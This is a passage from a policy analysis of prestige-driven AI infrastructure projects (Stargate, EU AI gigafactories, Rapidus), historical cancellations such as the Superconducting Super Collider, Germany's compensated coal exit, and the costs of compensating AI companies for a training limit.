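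Spreading the project across several sites makes it more expensive, because each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together. Prestige could explain why the government accepts these drawbacks. But the government also wants to build an industry that can replace oil and to secure access to American chips, and either aim could justify the extra spending.

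### The EU's gigafactories

In February 2025, von der Leyen spoke of four gigafactories and a €20 billion fund. That September she told the European Parliament, "We are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories." The formal call for bids, which officials had planned for late 2025, came only on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the call covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from companies. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* puts the public share at half of what the Commission first planned.

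The method of payment changed too. Draft plans from 2025 favoured grants of up to 35 per cent of the cost of computing equipment, but under the final rules public bodies instead promise to buy computing time once a site is running, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 per cent of the equipment's cost, and national governments must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase. Another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which member states haven't agreed.

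Companies would therefore bear most of the loss if construction failed. If a site opened but attracted few customers, public buyers would still have to pay for the time they had reserved.

Bidders have been cautious. In October, the EU extended the original 12 November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Large projects now have until 30 December. Medium-sized projects have until 4 February 2027 because some governments haven't finished budgeting for them, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

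No gigafactory is under construction, and some potential bidders doubt that enough European companies want to rent computers to train their own models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Deutsche Telekom is also wary of the economics. One Czech bidder is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it even if its bid fails, so that project doesn't depend on the EU's prestige or money.

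Officials have kept raising the political stakes anyway. The Portuguese government declared its AI gigafactory bid a "national strategic interest" on 26 November and guaranteed it a grid connection, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the delay very regrettable but still hoped projects could start within a year. She said 77 projects had expressed interest when the Commission had expected four or five, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Companies or officials behind each of those projects had a reason to want the programme, though at most seven projects can win.

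The sovereignty argument has weakened. The rules let large foreign cloud companies be a gigafactory's main early customers, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions.

### Rapidus in Japan

Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, relies mainly on public money. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido, but they invested a total of only ¥7.3 billion. By the end of 2025, the government's planned support had reached about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion). More private investors have joined since, but taxpayers would still bear most of the loss if Rapidus failed.

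Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and demonstrated a working transistor that July. It aims for mass production in 2027, but it has never made chips commercially and has to win customers from TSMC.

Status and security both help explain Japan's support for Rapidus. Japan made about half the world's chips in the late 1980s and makes about a tenth today, and officials worry about relying on Taiwan. A leader's personal reputation explains less, because three successive prime ministers have backed the programme. All three came from the same party, however, so Rapidus hasn't faced the kind of change in government that stopped the Edinburgh supercomputer.

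Japan has also let a national champion fail. In 2009, a state-owned bank put ¥30 billion into Elpida, the country's last big maker of memory chips. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it. The government has put nearly a hundred times as much into Rapidus, which might make it harder to abandon.

### What leaders protect

The four projects differ widely in who would lose from a cancellation:

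| Project | First promise | Latest position | Main losers if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | $500 billion | Abilene partly open; other sites being built or under contract | Developers, Oracle and lenders |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts on one site | First phase being built; the rest probably dispersed | G42 and its partners |
| EU gigafactories | Four sites, €20 billion fund | Up to seven sites, €10 billion of public money, none started | Private consortia |
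| Rapidus | Advanced chips by 2027 | Pilot line open | Japanese taxpayers |

In three of the four projects, leaders or companies have cut or changed the plan while keeping its name and its most impressive number. Stargate lost its Abilene expansion but reached 10 gigawatts on paper. The Abu Dhabi plan still totals 5 gigawatts, though probably not on one campus. The EU is the clearest case because the number of planned sites rose as the money fell. On e15's figures, public support per site would drop from €5 billion to about €1.4 billion. In November 2026, von der Leyen still cited seven gigafactories and €30 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

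Prestige therefore seems to protect a project's announcement better than its buildings. Like chipmakers, political leaders would probably resist a cap on computing power more than a limit on training, because a cap would reduce the gigawatts and chip counts they boast about.

### Prestige from safety

Governments have also sought prestige from making AI safe. In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Britain also set up a state institute to test AI models.

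Later hosts gave safety less emphasis. In May 2024, South Korea gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety, although 16 companies made safety commitments there. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI, and von der Leyen used it to launch the gigafactories. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India called the next meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and focused on economic development.

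The change came partly because each host wants an achievement of its own, and a leader gains little from repeating Sunak's. Governments can also announce investment totals more easily than accidents they prevented. But the summits are an imperfect test of prestige's influence, because Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris meeting and opposed much of the previous government's AI policy. The American position would probably have changed whoever was hosting.

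The British institute outlived Sunak's government, but the summits' focus on safety did not. The institute had staff, a budget and work to do, while each new summit host could choose a different theme. Governments could also claim credit for safety without accepting limits on construction. The UAE's ambassador, for instance, called the Abu Dhabi campus a model for deploying American technology responsibly.

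Safety work would give leaders more to boast about if other countries could see and compare the results. For example, a country might host a laboratory that rival governments trusted to check one another's models. The host would have a visible national achievement to defend, and closing the laboratory would embarrass a later leader in front of the governments that relied on it.

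## The Superconducting Super Collider and other programmes cancelled after large spending

Governments sometimes abandon a technology programme after spending a billion dollars or more on it. The best-documented American case is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy was building underground south of Dallas. It would have collided two beams of protons inside a 54-mile ring of magnets so that physicists could study what matter is made of. Congress stopped the work in October 1993, when the project had cost about $2 billion.

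### From approval to cancellation

Ronald Reagan's administration launched the collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, which Europe was challenging (Riordan, 2016, *A bridge too far*). The Department of Energy let states compete for the site, and 25 did, according to *The Site Contest for Fermilab* (Westfall, 1989). Texas won in November 1988 and pledged up to $1 billion. Physics Today (1988) put the number of construction jobs at about 5,000 and reported that concrete industry lobbyists were calling the project "the big pour". The finished laboratory was expected to provide more than 2,000 skilled jobs.

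In 1987, the department told Congress the collider would cost $5.3 billion. By January 1991, its estimate was $8.25 billion, according to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993). Much of the increase came from design changes to ensure the machine would produce enough collisions. In June 1993, GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put the total at more than $11 billion. The department had left out $1.2 billion it expected others to pay, and limits on annual funding would add at least $1.6 billion.

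The House of Representatives voted 331–92 in June 1989 to build the Superconducting Super Collider. Three years later it voted 232–181 to end the project, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Super Collider* (1992), but the Senate rescued it. On 24 June 1993 the House again voted to end it, by 280–150. The Senate rescued it again on 30 September by 57–42, but ten more senators voted against the project than in 1992, according to *Back from the Precipice* (1993) in FYI, AIP's science policy newsletter.

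On 19 October, supporters in the House tried to avoid another direct vote on the collider and lost. The House then voted 282–143 to instruct its negotiators to insist on cancellation, as AIP's FYI reported in *Back to the Precipice* (1993). Two days later the Senate's negotiators gave in. The final deal redirected that year's $640 million from construction to closing the site, where crews had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel. *It's Over* (1993), also from AIP's FYI, projected that the decision would affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide.

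### What finishing would have cost

To decide without counting the $2 billion it couldn't recover, Congress had to compare the cost of finishing with the cost of stopping. GAO estimated that finishing would cost at least another $9 billion. Stopping would cost about $640 million, so finishing made sense only if the results were worth more than about $8.4 billion. The department's own estimate gives a threshold of about $5.6 billion. Texas and foreign governments would have paid some of the bill in either case.

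In 1993, the estimated cost of finishing the collider was higher than the 1987 estimate for the whole project. If the 1987 estimate had been right, only $3.3 billion would have remained, and Congress would have had a much better reason to finish. The two estimates cover slightly different items, but costs had clearly grown faster than construction progressed.

Congress caused some of this cost growth. Each year it gave the project less than the department requested, which delayed the work, and the department calculated that every year of delay could add about $400 million. Cutting the annual budget therefore raised the total cost, which gave opponents another argument for cancellation.

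The benefits were hard to price. The Congressional Budget Office did not expect the research results to pay for themselves for decades. Physicists also had an alternative in the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was planning. Opponents asked why Americans didn't join that project instead. The American machine would have had nearly three times the collision energy, so the case for finishing it rested largely on what the extra energy might reveal. In 2012, physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson, the particle both machines were meant to look for, while running their collider at about half its design energy.

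Cancelling was therefore a defensible choice in 1993. The project's leaders had missed a better chance to save money in 1990, before most of the construction. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had suggested a slightly smaller machine that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars less, but an advisory panel unanimously kept the original design. Riordan thinks the reasons were partly political, since a smaller collider would have looked too much like the European one.

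### Why the contracts did not save it

The collider had beneficiaries well outside Texas. The association that managed it had 79 member universities. General Dynamics planned to make magnets in Louisiana, the home state of Senator Bennett Johnston, the project's leading defender in Congress. Silvex, a metal-plating company in Maine with 80 employees, was close to winning a $65 million contract when Congress ended the project, according to the Portland Press Herald (1993).

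But these stakes were small or uncertain in most places. An even spread of the 15,000 jobs would have given each congressional district about 34. The project was also only about one-fifth complete (Los Angeles Times, 1993), so many suppliers, like Silvex, were hoping for future business more than protecting existing business.

Texas had much more at stake, but its influence was shrinking. When Texas was chosen as the site, congressional sources told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that few states were better able to get such a project through Congress. Jim Wright of Fort Worth resigned as Speaker of the House in 1989, George Bush lost the presidency in 1992, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen left Congress to run the Treasury in January 1993. The state's enthusiasm for the jobs also helped opponents present the collider as a favour to Texas.

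The usual explanations for the Super Collider's cancellation are easier to judge by comparison with two projects that survived, CERN's collider and the space station. The station was much more expensive than the Super Collider. *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (AIP's FYI, 1993) reports that the House kept the station by a single vote in the same week that it rejected the Super Collider.

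Cost growth was only part of the reason the Super Collider was cancelled. The estimated cost of CERN's collider also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, but CERN's governing council generally works by consensus and protects projects from yearly votes on whether to continue. The Super Collider's managers also lacked a working system for tracking costs until it was too late to repair their reputation. According to AIP's FYI, John Dingell, a powerful House Democrat, said the project ranked "among the worst projects we have seen" for contract mismanagement.

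The federal deficit explains why Congress wanted to cut something. Dennis Eckart, who led the 1992 attempt to end the project, told supporters of a balanced-budget amendment that this was their chance to vote the way they had talked. In 1993, Congress and President Bill Clinton agreed to keep discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, roughly flat, without adjusting for inflation. Cohen and Noll (1995) argue in *Privatizing Public Research* that this made research an obvious target because health care and pension costs kept rising.

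A cap also gives defenders of other programmes a reason to oppose an expensive newcomer, which creates the organised opponents that Coate and Morris's lobbying model leaves out. The collider had to compete each year with energy and water projects in the same bill. But the space station faced the deficit too, so the deficit can't explain why only the collider was cancelled.

Rivalry among scientists did the collider some damage. Philip Anderson of Princeton and other physicists from outside particle physics publicly opposed it when its costs rose, and Riordan believes they weakened support in the House. But many scientists also disliked the space station.

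The end of the Cold War removed another source of support. GAO expected no direct national security benefits from the collider, but Congress had long backed physics partly because of its connection with defence. The Berlin Wall fell five months after the 331–92 vote, which fits this explanation. But the end of the Cold War also affected both projects.

The House had already voted to end the project in 1992, so the 110 representatives who first took office in January 1993 can't have started the revolt, but they probably made the defeat larger. Party loyalty mattered little in the October vote. *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (AIP's FYI, 1993) lists 143 supporters, 85 of them Democrats, so about a third of each party backed the collider.

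The lack of foreign partners best distinguishes the collider from the two projects that survived. Europe, Japan and Canada had joined the space station, and more than 20 countries financed CERN's machine. The Energy Department wanted $1.7 billion from abroad for the Super Collider but was confident of only about $400 million. Other governments had little reason to pay for a project whose stated purpose was American leadership. Early in 1993, the energy secretary drafted a letter in which Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. Clinton's advisers objected because they cared more about Japanese aid to Russia, and the letter was never sent.

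Holding a separate vote on the collider in 1993 also mattered, because it let members from the other 49 states save money without voting against projects they wanted in the same bill. The separate vote on solar tariffs in 2023 instead made it easy for members to help a local factory. A separate vote evidently helps local interests only when enough members have them.

### Three earlier cancellations and Concorde

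Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, studied three other American programmes that Congress ended. Each had lost much of its original justification by then:

| Programme | Period | Approximate public spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | 1963–71 | $1 billion | Public opposition to noise, doubts about sales |
| Clinch River breeder reactor | 1972–83 | $1.7 billion | Uranium stayed plentiful, electricity demand slowed |
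| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980–86 | $3 billion on synthetic fuels generally | Oil prices fell |
| Super Collider | 1987–93 | $2 billion | Costs rose, foreign money didn't arrive |

The government began the supersonic airliner programme to compete with Britain and France, and Boeing was to build the aircraft. Manufacturers were originally expected to pay a quarter of the development cost, but the government later agreed to pay 90 per cent. Campaigners warned about sonic booms and airport noise, and economists doubted that airlines would buy enough aircraft. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter from a 1974 book on scientists in politics, quotes a supporter who accused scientists opposed to the aircraft of "scare techniques". The Senate voted 51–46 to end funding in March 1971. In May the House tried to revive the project, but Boeing wanted at least another $500 million to restart, and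 the Senate refused.

The Clinch River project in Tennessee was meant to demonstrate a breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that opposed the project, says in *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977) that government and industry were to split the estimated $500 million cost equally. Congress then capped industry's share at $250 million, however much costs rose, and by 1977 the estimate was $2.2 billion. That year the House voted 246–162 against ending the project and 206–196 against making industry pay half of any large further overrun.

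President Jimmy Carter opposed the reactor because its plutonium could be used in weapons, but the project survived until October 1983, when the Senate voted 56–40 against more funding. By then the estimated total cost was about $4 billion, so finishing the reactor, like finishing the Super Collider, would have cost more than the original estimate for the whole project. Free-market groups and environmentalists had campaigned together against it.

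Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after a sharp rise in oil prices, to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. The plan was for up to $88 billion of support and production equal to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Oil prices began to fall in 1981. The corporation backed only a few projects and lost support through management scandals, and Congress voted to abolish it in December 1985. The $3 billion in the table is the Cato Institute's figure for the total it says the government wasted on creating a synthetic fuels industry. Cato opposes such programmes, and the figure probably covers more than the corporation.

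A plant may keep running after the policy that funded it ends. In 1985, the owners of a North Dakota plant that turned coal into gas defaulted on a federal loan of about $1.5 billion. The government took over the plant, then sold it in 1988 for $85 million to an electricity cooperative that kept it running. Few investors would have built it at the original cost, but the new owner needed only to earn more than it spent on coal and wages. Data centres could similarly keep operating after their first owners went bankrupt, and would still have workers and local governments to defend them.

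Britain and France continued with Concorde, their supersonic airliner, even though its cost also rose sharply. They expected to spend about £150–170 million on development when they signed a treaty in 1962, but eventually spent more than £1 billion. Only 14 aircraft entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, which flew them until 2003.

The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, but Britain had a legal reason to continue with the aircraft as well. A new Labour government wanted to withdraw in 1964 but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause, and its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. Stopping would therefore have been expensive even before the two countries had spent much on the project. Congress, by contrast, could cancel Boeing's supersonic airliner without anyone else's consent.

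A treaty could protect an AI commitment in the same way. It would make jointly built computing centres harder to cancel and an agreed limit on training harder to abandon. For either agreement to resemble Concorde's, a country that left would have to face a real penalty, such as damages or the loss of access to chips.

### *The Technology Pork Barrel*

Cohen and colleagues combine an economic theory of when governments should pay for research with a political theory of when they do. They test both on six histories: the three cancelled programmes, the space shuttle, communications satellites and solar cells. For each programme, they compare what officials knew about its likely costs and benefits with the decisions to expand, redirect or end it.

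They judged four of the six programmes to be failures. Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that a programme failed if it wasn't changed after people learned that it probably wouldn't work. Commercial failure alone didn't count, because research is uncertain and some projects should disappoint. The satellites easily repaid their cost, and Cohen considered the solar programme a technical success.

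Support for a programme usually builds around a public worry, such as dependence on foreign oil or competition with the Soviet Union. It grows when officials move from small experiments to a large demonstration plant, because construction brings contracts to many districts. The Clinch River breeder reactor had lost its economic case by 1975, but contracts all over the country helped keep it going for another eight years. Its rising cost took money from breeder research that might have been useful later. Scientists learn from this to make a project so large that it "becomes a monster in its own right", in Cohen's words.

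Support for a programme fades when people worry less about the problem it was meant to solve. Cohen said that funding for alternative energy "dropped like a rock" after oil became cheaper. Technical failure matters less than one would expect, partly because officials worry about the jobs that cancellation would destroy. Cohen and Noll therefore doubt that cost-sharing protects taxpayers. Companies are supposed to end bad projects by withdrawing, but in large projects the government may take over their share, as it did with the airliner.

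Success can also put a programme at risk of cancellation. Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, says that officials cancelled the satellite and solar programmes too early because the new technologies had begun to create losers among companies. Politicians prefer programmes that include a whole industry, since nobody in it has a reason to complain. A government that funded one AI developer might face more opposition from that developer's rivals if the funding succeeded than if it failed.

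Opponents of government technology policy have cited the book in support, though Cohen and colleagues accept that companies underinvest in research and that governments should help. Supporters of public investment consider a wider range of technologies. The American Prospect (1992), for example, listed computers and jet engines alongside supersonic transport and synthetic fuel plants. One technology as valuable as the computer could make up for the losses from many failures, so six cases can't show whether public support is worthwhile overall.

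A 2022 study that compared research projects chosen by politicians with those chosen by competition poses a more direct challenge. The researchers concluded that nobody should assume the politicians' choices perform worse, House of Innovation reports in *Are politically-selected research and development projects always inferior?*. But they studied research grants, which are easier to end than a half-built reactor.

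The Super Collider partly contradicts the book, since Congress ended it less than three years after the large increase in its estimated cost. The four cancelled programmes suggest that contracts delay cancellation more than they prevent it. But looking only at cancelled programmes makes cancellation seem more common than it is. The space shuttle, for example, which Cohen also considered a failure, flew until 2011.

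### One public payer

These programmes were easier to stop than most AI development would be because they depended on public money. The House and the Senate both had to approve the Super Collider's funding every year, so the House could end it by refusing. AI companies could continue their work unless the House, the Senate and usually the president all agreed to a law to slow or stop it.

AI companies also have customers, and can use the revenue to keep building after a government withdraws its support. The collider would have earned almost nothing. Private investment doesn't count towards a federal spending cap, so people who defend spending on hospitals or roads have no budgetary reason to oppose it.

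Private projects can still end faster than public ones if investors lose confidence. Noll argues that governments find poorly performing projects harder to stop than private investors do, because officials must consider the political effect of lost jobs. Oracle and OpenAI, for instance, dropped an expansion in Texas without needing a vote. But each company decides only for itself, and a competitor may buy the chips it no longer wants.

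The cancelled programmes are a better guide to AI projects that depend on public budgets, such as the EU's planned gigafactories. They also show how a temporary halt can become permanent. Once Boeing and the collider laboratory lost their staff, restarting would have meant paying again to rebuild the teams. An AI developer that paused training could keep its researchers working on safety and its chips serving customers, so it could resume much more easily. That makes a pause less costly to try, but the company could also end it with little more than a decision.

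## Germany's coal exit: paying owners to close

Germany offered the owners of coal power stations money to close plants they had planned to keep running. A government can't end a profitable private business by refusing to fund it, which is how Congress stopped the Super Collider. In 2022, coal still supplied 31 per cent of Germany's electricity. About two-thirds of that came from lignite, a soft brown coal that power stations burn close to the mine, and the rest from imported hard coal.

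### The coal commission and the 2020 law

In June 2018, the government appointed what became known as the coal commission. Its 28 voting members came from industry associations, trade unions, environmental groups, universities and the mining regions. In January 2019, all but one voted to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The exception represented villages threatened by a mine in the east. The environmental groups backed the plan, although they thought 2038 was too late.

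A year later, federal ministers settled the lignite companies' payments in late-night talks with the four mining states, as Fortune (2020) reports, and the coal exit law followed in August 2020. Most of the money was for places:

| Recipient | Amount | How officials set it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining regions | up to €40 billion by 2038 | Separate law on regional aid |
| Older coal workers | up to about €5 billion | Early-retirement payments |
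| RWE, lignite in the west | €2.6 billion | Negotiation |
| LEAG, lignite in the east | up to €1.75 billion | Negotiation |
| Hard-coal owners | €317 million in the first round | Auctions |

Owners of hard-coal plants submitted sealed bids stating how much they wanted for each megawatt they closed. Officials adjusted the bids for emissions and accepted the best-value ones first. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes three rules that discouraged owners from holding out for more. The maximum payment fell over time, and the oldest plant had to close unpaid if a round attracted too few bids. From 2027, the state could order any plant to close without compensation.

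An auction would not have worked for lignite because RWE and LEAG owned 90 per cent of the capacity, and closing a power station also affects the mine that feeds it. The government therefore negotiated a contract that set each company's payment and closing dates. In return, the companies gave up their right to sue. This was valuable to the government because Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2016 that the state could end nuclear power but owed the operators some compensation. The government settled with the nuclear companies for about €2.4 billion in 2021.

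### What the European Commission accepted

EU governments need the European Commission's approval to subsidise a company. The Commission began investigating the lignite payments in March 2021. It doubted that such old plants would have run as long as Germany assumed, and thought the government had used outdated prices for carbon permits. RWE, however, put its losses at €8.7 billion, including €5.5 billion in lost profit.

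Russia's invasion of Ukraine then changed the economics of closing coal plants. The average wholesale price of German electricity rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. In October 2022, RWE agreed to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. It received no extra compensation, but two older units could run for 15 months longer while prices were high.

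Germany submitted a new calculation covering only the units that would close by March 2025, and only their lost profits up to the end of 2026. Those profits came to €2.2 billion in present value, which counts later money as worth less than money today. The €2.6 billion for RWE, spread over ten yearly instalments, had a present value of €1.7 billion. The European Commission accepted this as enough to show that RWE was not being overpaid (*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418*, 2023). The test compared the payment with lost profits, so it couldn't show whether RWE would have accepted less.

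LEAG's contract could not take effect until it received approval in November 2025 (Energie-Chronik, *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force*, 2025). About €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation is for repairing mining damage, and up to €550 million depends on conditions (Nordot, *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out*). A formula will determine its lost profits (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*), so LEAG should receive little for them if its plants would have made little money.

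### Did Germany overpay?

Critics' compensation figures were much lower than the government's. Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020), in *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, calculated what a fixed set of rules would have paid and found that the planned payments would give LEAG about €1 billion too much. RWE would get €0.9 billion too much if adapting its mines cost €1 billion, but nothing extra if it cost €2 billion.

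The government kept its compensation formula secret until Greenpeace obtained it through an information request. Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) identified three assumptions that inflated the result. One was that closing a plant early saves none of its fixed costs, such as staff and maintenance. The analysis on Greenpeace's website shows how much each assumption affected the result. Clean Energy Wire's *NGOs obtain govt calculations for coal exit compensations* reports the lowest estimate, which came from environmental groups.

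| Estimate | Justified payment to both companies |
|---|---|
| Agreed in 2020 | €4.35 billion |
| Matthes and colleagues | about €2.5–3.4 billion |
| Ember, compensating for three years of profits instead of four to five | €2.8 billion |
| Ember, counting some savings in fixed costs | €2.1 billion |
| Environmental groups | €0.34 billion |

Given what people knew in 2020, the critics were probably right. In its new calculation, Germany found no lost profits for the first unit RWE closed, at the end of 2020. It found lost profits for the other eight partly because it valued their electricity at prices from December 2021 or later. A war that neither side had foreseen made RWE's fixed payment easier to justify. A formula tied to market prices would have paid less if electricity had stayed cheap, but could have cost taxpayers more in 2022.

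The hard-coal auctions had a different weakness. In the first round, owners had to stop selling power just a month after winning, which suited those who had already planned to close. Srivastav and Zaehringer also note that two-thirds of the winning capacity was in modern plants. These ran more often, so their total emissions were higher, which improved their ranking even though they polluted less per unit of electricity. During the energy crisis, the government let 12 closed plants, with 40 per cent of the capacity it had bought out, return temporarily to the market.

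Payments for workers can also help their employers. Lignite companies already offered early retirement, so the state scheme would save them €1.7 billion, according to MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019). A 2030 exit would cost lignite miners an estimated €2.2 billion in lifetime income, mainly because their next jobs would pay less and be less secure. Middle-aged miners would lose the most, but early-retirement payments don't reach them.

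### What the payments bought

The main argument for paying owners is that it divides the opponents of closure. RWE now has little reason to join others in fighting to keep coal. In August 2026, its chief executive, Markus Krebber, said the company still planned to stop using coal on 31 March 2030, according to cash.ch's *RWE plant weiter Kohleausstieg 2030*. The government may put the last three units into reserve until the end of 2033, but Krebber wants the state to pay all the costs, including carbon permits.

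The government was supposed to review the exit by 15 August 2026, but the economy ministry is waiting for the results of tenders for new gas plants. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026) quotes a Social Democratic leader in the region who called the 2030 date a mistake. Katherina Reiche, the economy minister, supports the date if the gas plants are ready in time, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest* (2026). Seyfferth (2026), in *Braunkohleausstieg 2030*, does not expect the decision about the reserve until 2027.

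Compensation seems to have ended RWE's opposition, but it couldn't settle customers' worries about supply and prices. An AI slowdown would have the same problem if hospitals or other businesses feared losing services they relied on, even after developers had accepted payment.

Germany may also have paid for a slower exit than the market would have brought about. The environmental law group ClientEarth told the European Commission that rising carbon prices would have closed most lignite plants before 2038. That forecast was plausible in 2020 but looked much less certain two years later. LEAG's last plants are still due to close in 2038, as Clean Energy Wire reports, and an earlier date remains controversial in eastern Germany.

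Other governments have spent less. When the Netherlands banned coal power, it compensated only the one plant that had to close without a transition period. Ontario's provincial power company owned the remaining coal plants, so it wrote off their value. Alberta set aside just over C$1 billion for the private owners of its plants.

### The US tobacco buyout

From the 1930s, the US government used quotas to limit how much tobacco farmers could sell. Quotas became valuable property, and many owners rented theirs to other farmers. Some owners had paid full price for their quotas, so abolishing the system without compensation would have cost them money even if they had never made unusual profits from it.

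Congress ended the tobacco quota system in 2004. Quota owners received $7 and active growers $3 for each pound of quota, spread over ten years. Congress made tobacco manufacturers and importers pay the total of about $9.6 billion. The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, and the quotas have not returned.

The tobacco buyout removed a policy's defenders, but it also let anyone grow as much tobacco as they liked. The Senate had tied the payments to regulation of cigarettes by the Food and Drug Administration, but the final law left that out, and the agency did not get that power until 2009. A government that wanted AI companies to accept both money and a limit on training would do better to put both in the same law.

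### What an AI company might lose

To see how much an AI company might claim, suppose it has spent $10 billion on a data centre, with $6 billion for chips that last five years and $4 billion for buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The data centre's book value is what the company paid minus depreciation, the part of the cost it has already written off. If the company writes off each cost evenly over the asset's life, the chips have a book value of $3.6 billion after two years, as do the buildings and equipment, for a total of $7.2 billion.

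If a limit on frontier training left 80 per cent of that value usable, because the company could still run existing models for customers, the loss would be $1.44 billion. If the limit came after four years, the book value would be $4.4 billion and the loss $0.88 billion, provided the company hadn't bought replacement chips. A cap on total computing power that left 30 per cent usable after two years would cost $5.04 billion.

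The loss also depends on how long chips really last:

| Chip lifetime | Loss after two years | Loss after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| 5 years | $1.44 billion | $0.88 billion |
| 6 years | $1.52 billion | $1.04 billion |

Five years is close to the server life that large companies assume in their accounts. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years would be more realistic, because newer chips quickly make older ones uncompetitive. But a Google executive said that year that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Old chips can keep earning money while demand is strong, so their useful life could shorten if demand fell.

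The 80 per cent figure is also uncertain. If every developer switched its training chips to serving customers at the same time, the price of those services could fall and each data centre would be worth less. Sites far from cities might have fewer customers. A company would therefore have good reason to claim more than this calculation allows.

### What book value leaves out

Germany agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion to close its lignite units, far more than the book value they would have had at closing. Fourteen of the 16 units would have been fully written off by the closing dates in the 2020 law, and the other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030, excluding land. The compensation was higher because an old plant can remain profitable after it has been written off.

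An AI developer could similarly claim profits from models it had not yet trained. Its share price includes investors' guesses about those profits, so a training limit could reduce the company's market value by far more than $1.44 billion per site. But compensating shareholders for that fall would pay them for profits the company might never have made. If the limit was needed to prevent serious harm, the public would also be paying the company not to risk causing that harm.

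Debt affects who bears the loss. If the company in the example still owed $6 billion after two years, a limit that cut the site's value from $7.2 billion to $5.76 billion would leave the site worth less than the debt. Shareholders would lose their entire stake, and lenders might lose money too. A government worried about banks or pension funds might then pay to protect lenders, even if it saw no reason to compensate the developer.

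No well-known proposal would compensate AI companies for a slowdown. Barnett's detailed plan for restraining AI includes no payment to them. US courts rarely order compensation when a regulation reduces the value of property without taking it, so payment for a training limit would probably be a political choice rather than a legal requirement. Foreign investors may have stronger claims under investment treaties, one of which LEAG cited in its case.

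### Paying without encouraging construction

A promise of compensation can encourage the investment that a government later has to buy out. In the earlier example of option value, a company expected to gain 10 by building a data centre at once and 32.5 by waiting to learn whether a slowdown was necessary. If the government promised to refund its whole loss of 60, the expected gain from building at once would rise to 40. Any refund above 45 would make building at once better than waiting.

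Srivastav and Zaehringer think this danger is small for coal. A new plant would need a large payment to close and would probably lose the auction to older ones, and Germany prohibits new coal plants. The danger is much greater for AI because companies are still building at record speed. A government could reduce it by compensating only for equipment that companies had ordered before it first announced the limit, although early rumours of payment could still start a rush of orders.

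Advance notice could replace much of the compensation, as the Dutch transition period did. If a company learned of a limit five years ahead, it would write off all its current chips before the limit began. Only its buildings and power equipment would lose value because of the limit. Notice is less useful if the danger is urgent, and companies might use the notice period to train as many powerful models as they could.

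Governments would probably have to negotiate with AI developers, as Germany did with RWE, because a handful of them do most frontier training. An auction might help if many companies owned suitable data centres. Governments would also need to define what they were buying. If they paid for each chip switched off, companies would offer their oldest ones first. Some might offer projects they had already dropped, such as the Stargate expansion in Abilene. A company that took the money and then sold its chips abroad could move the training elsewhere.

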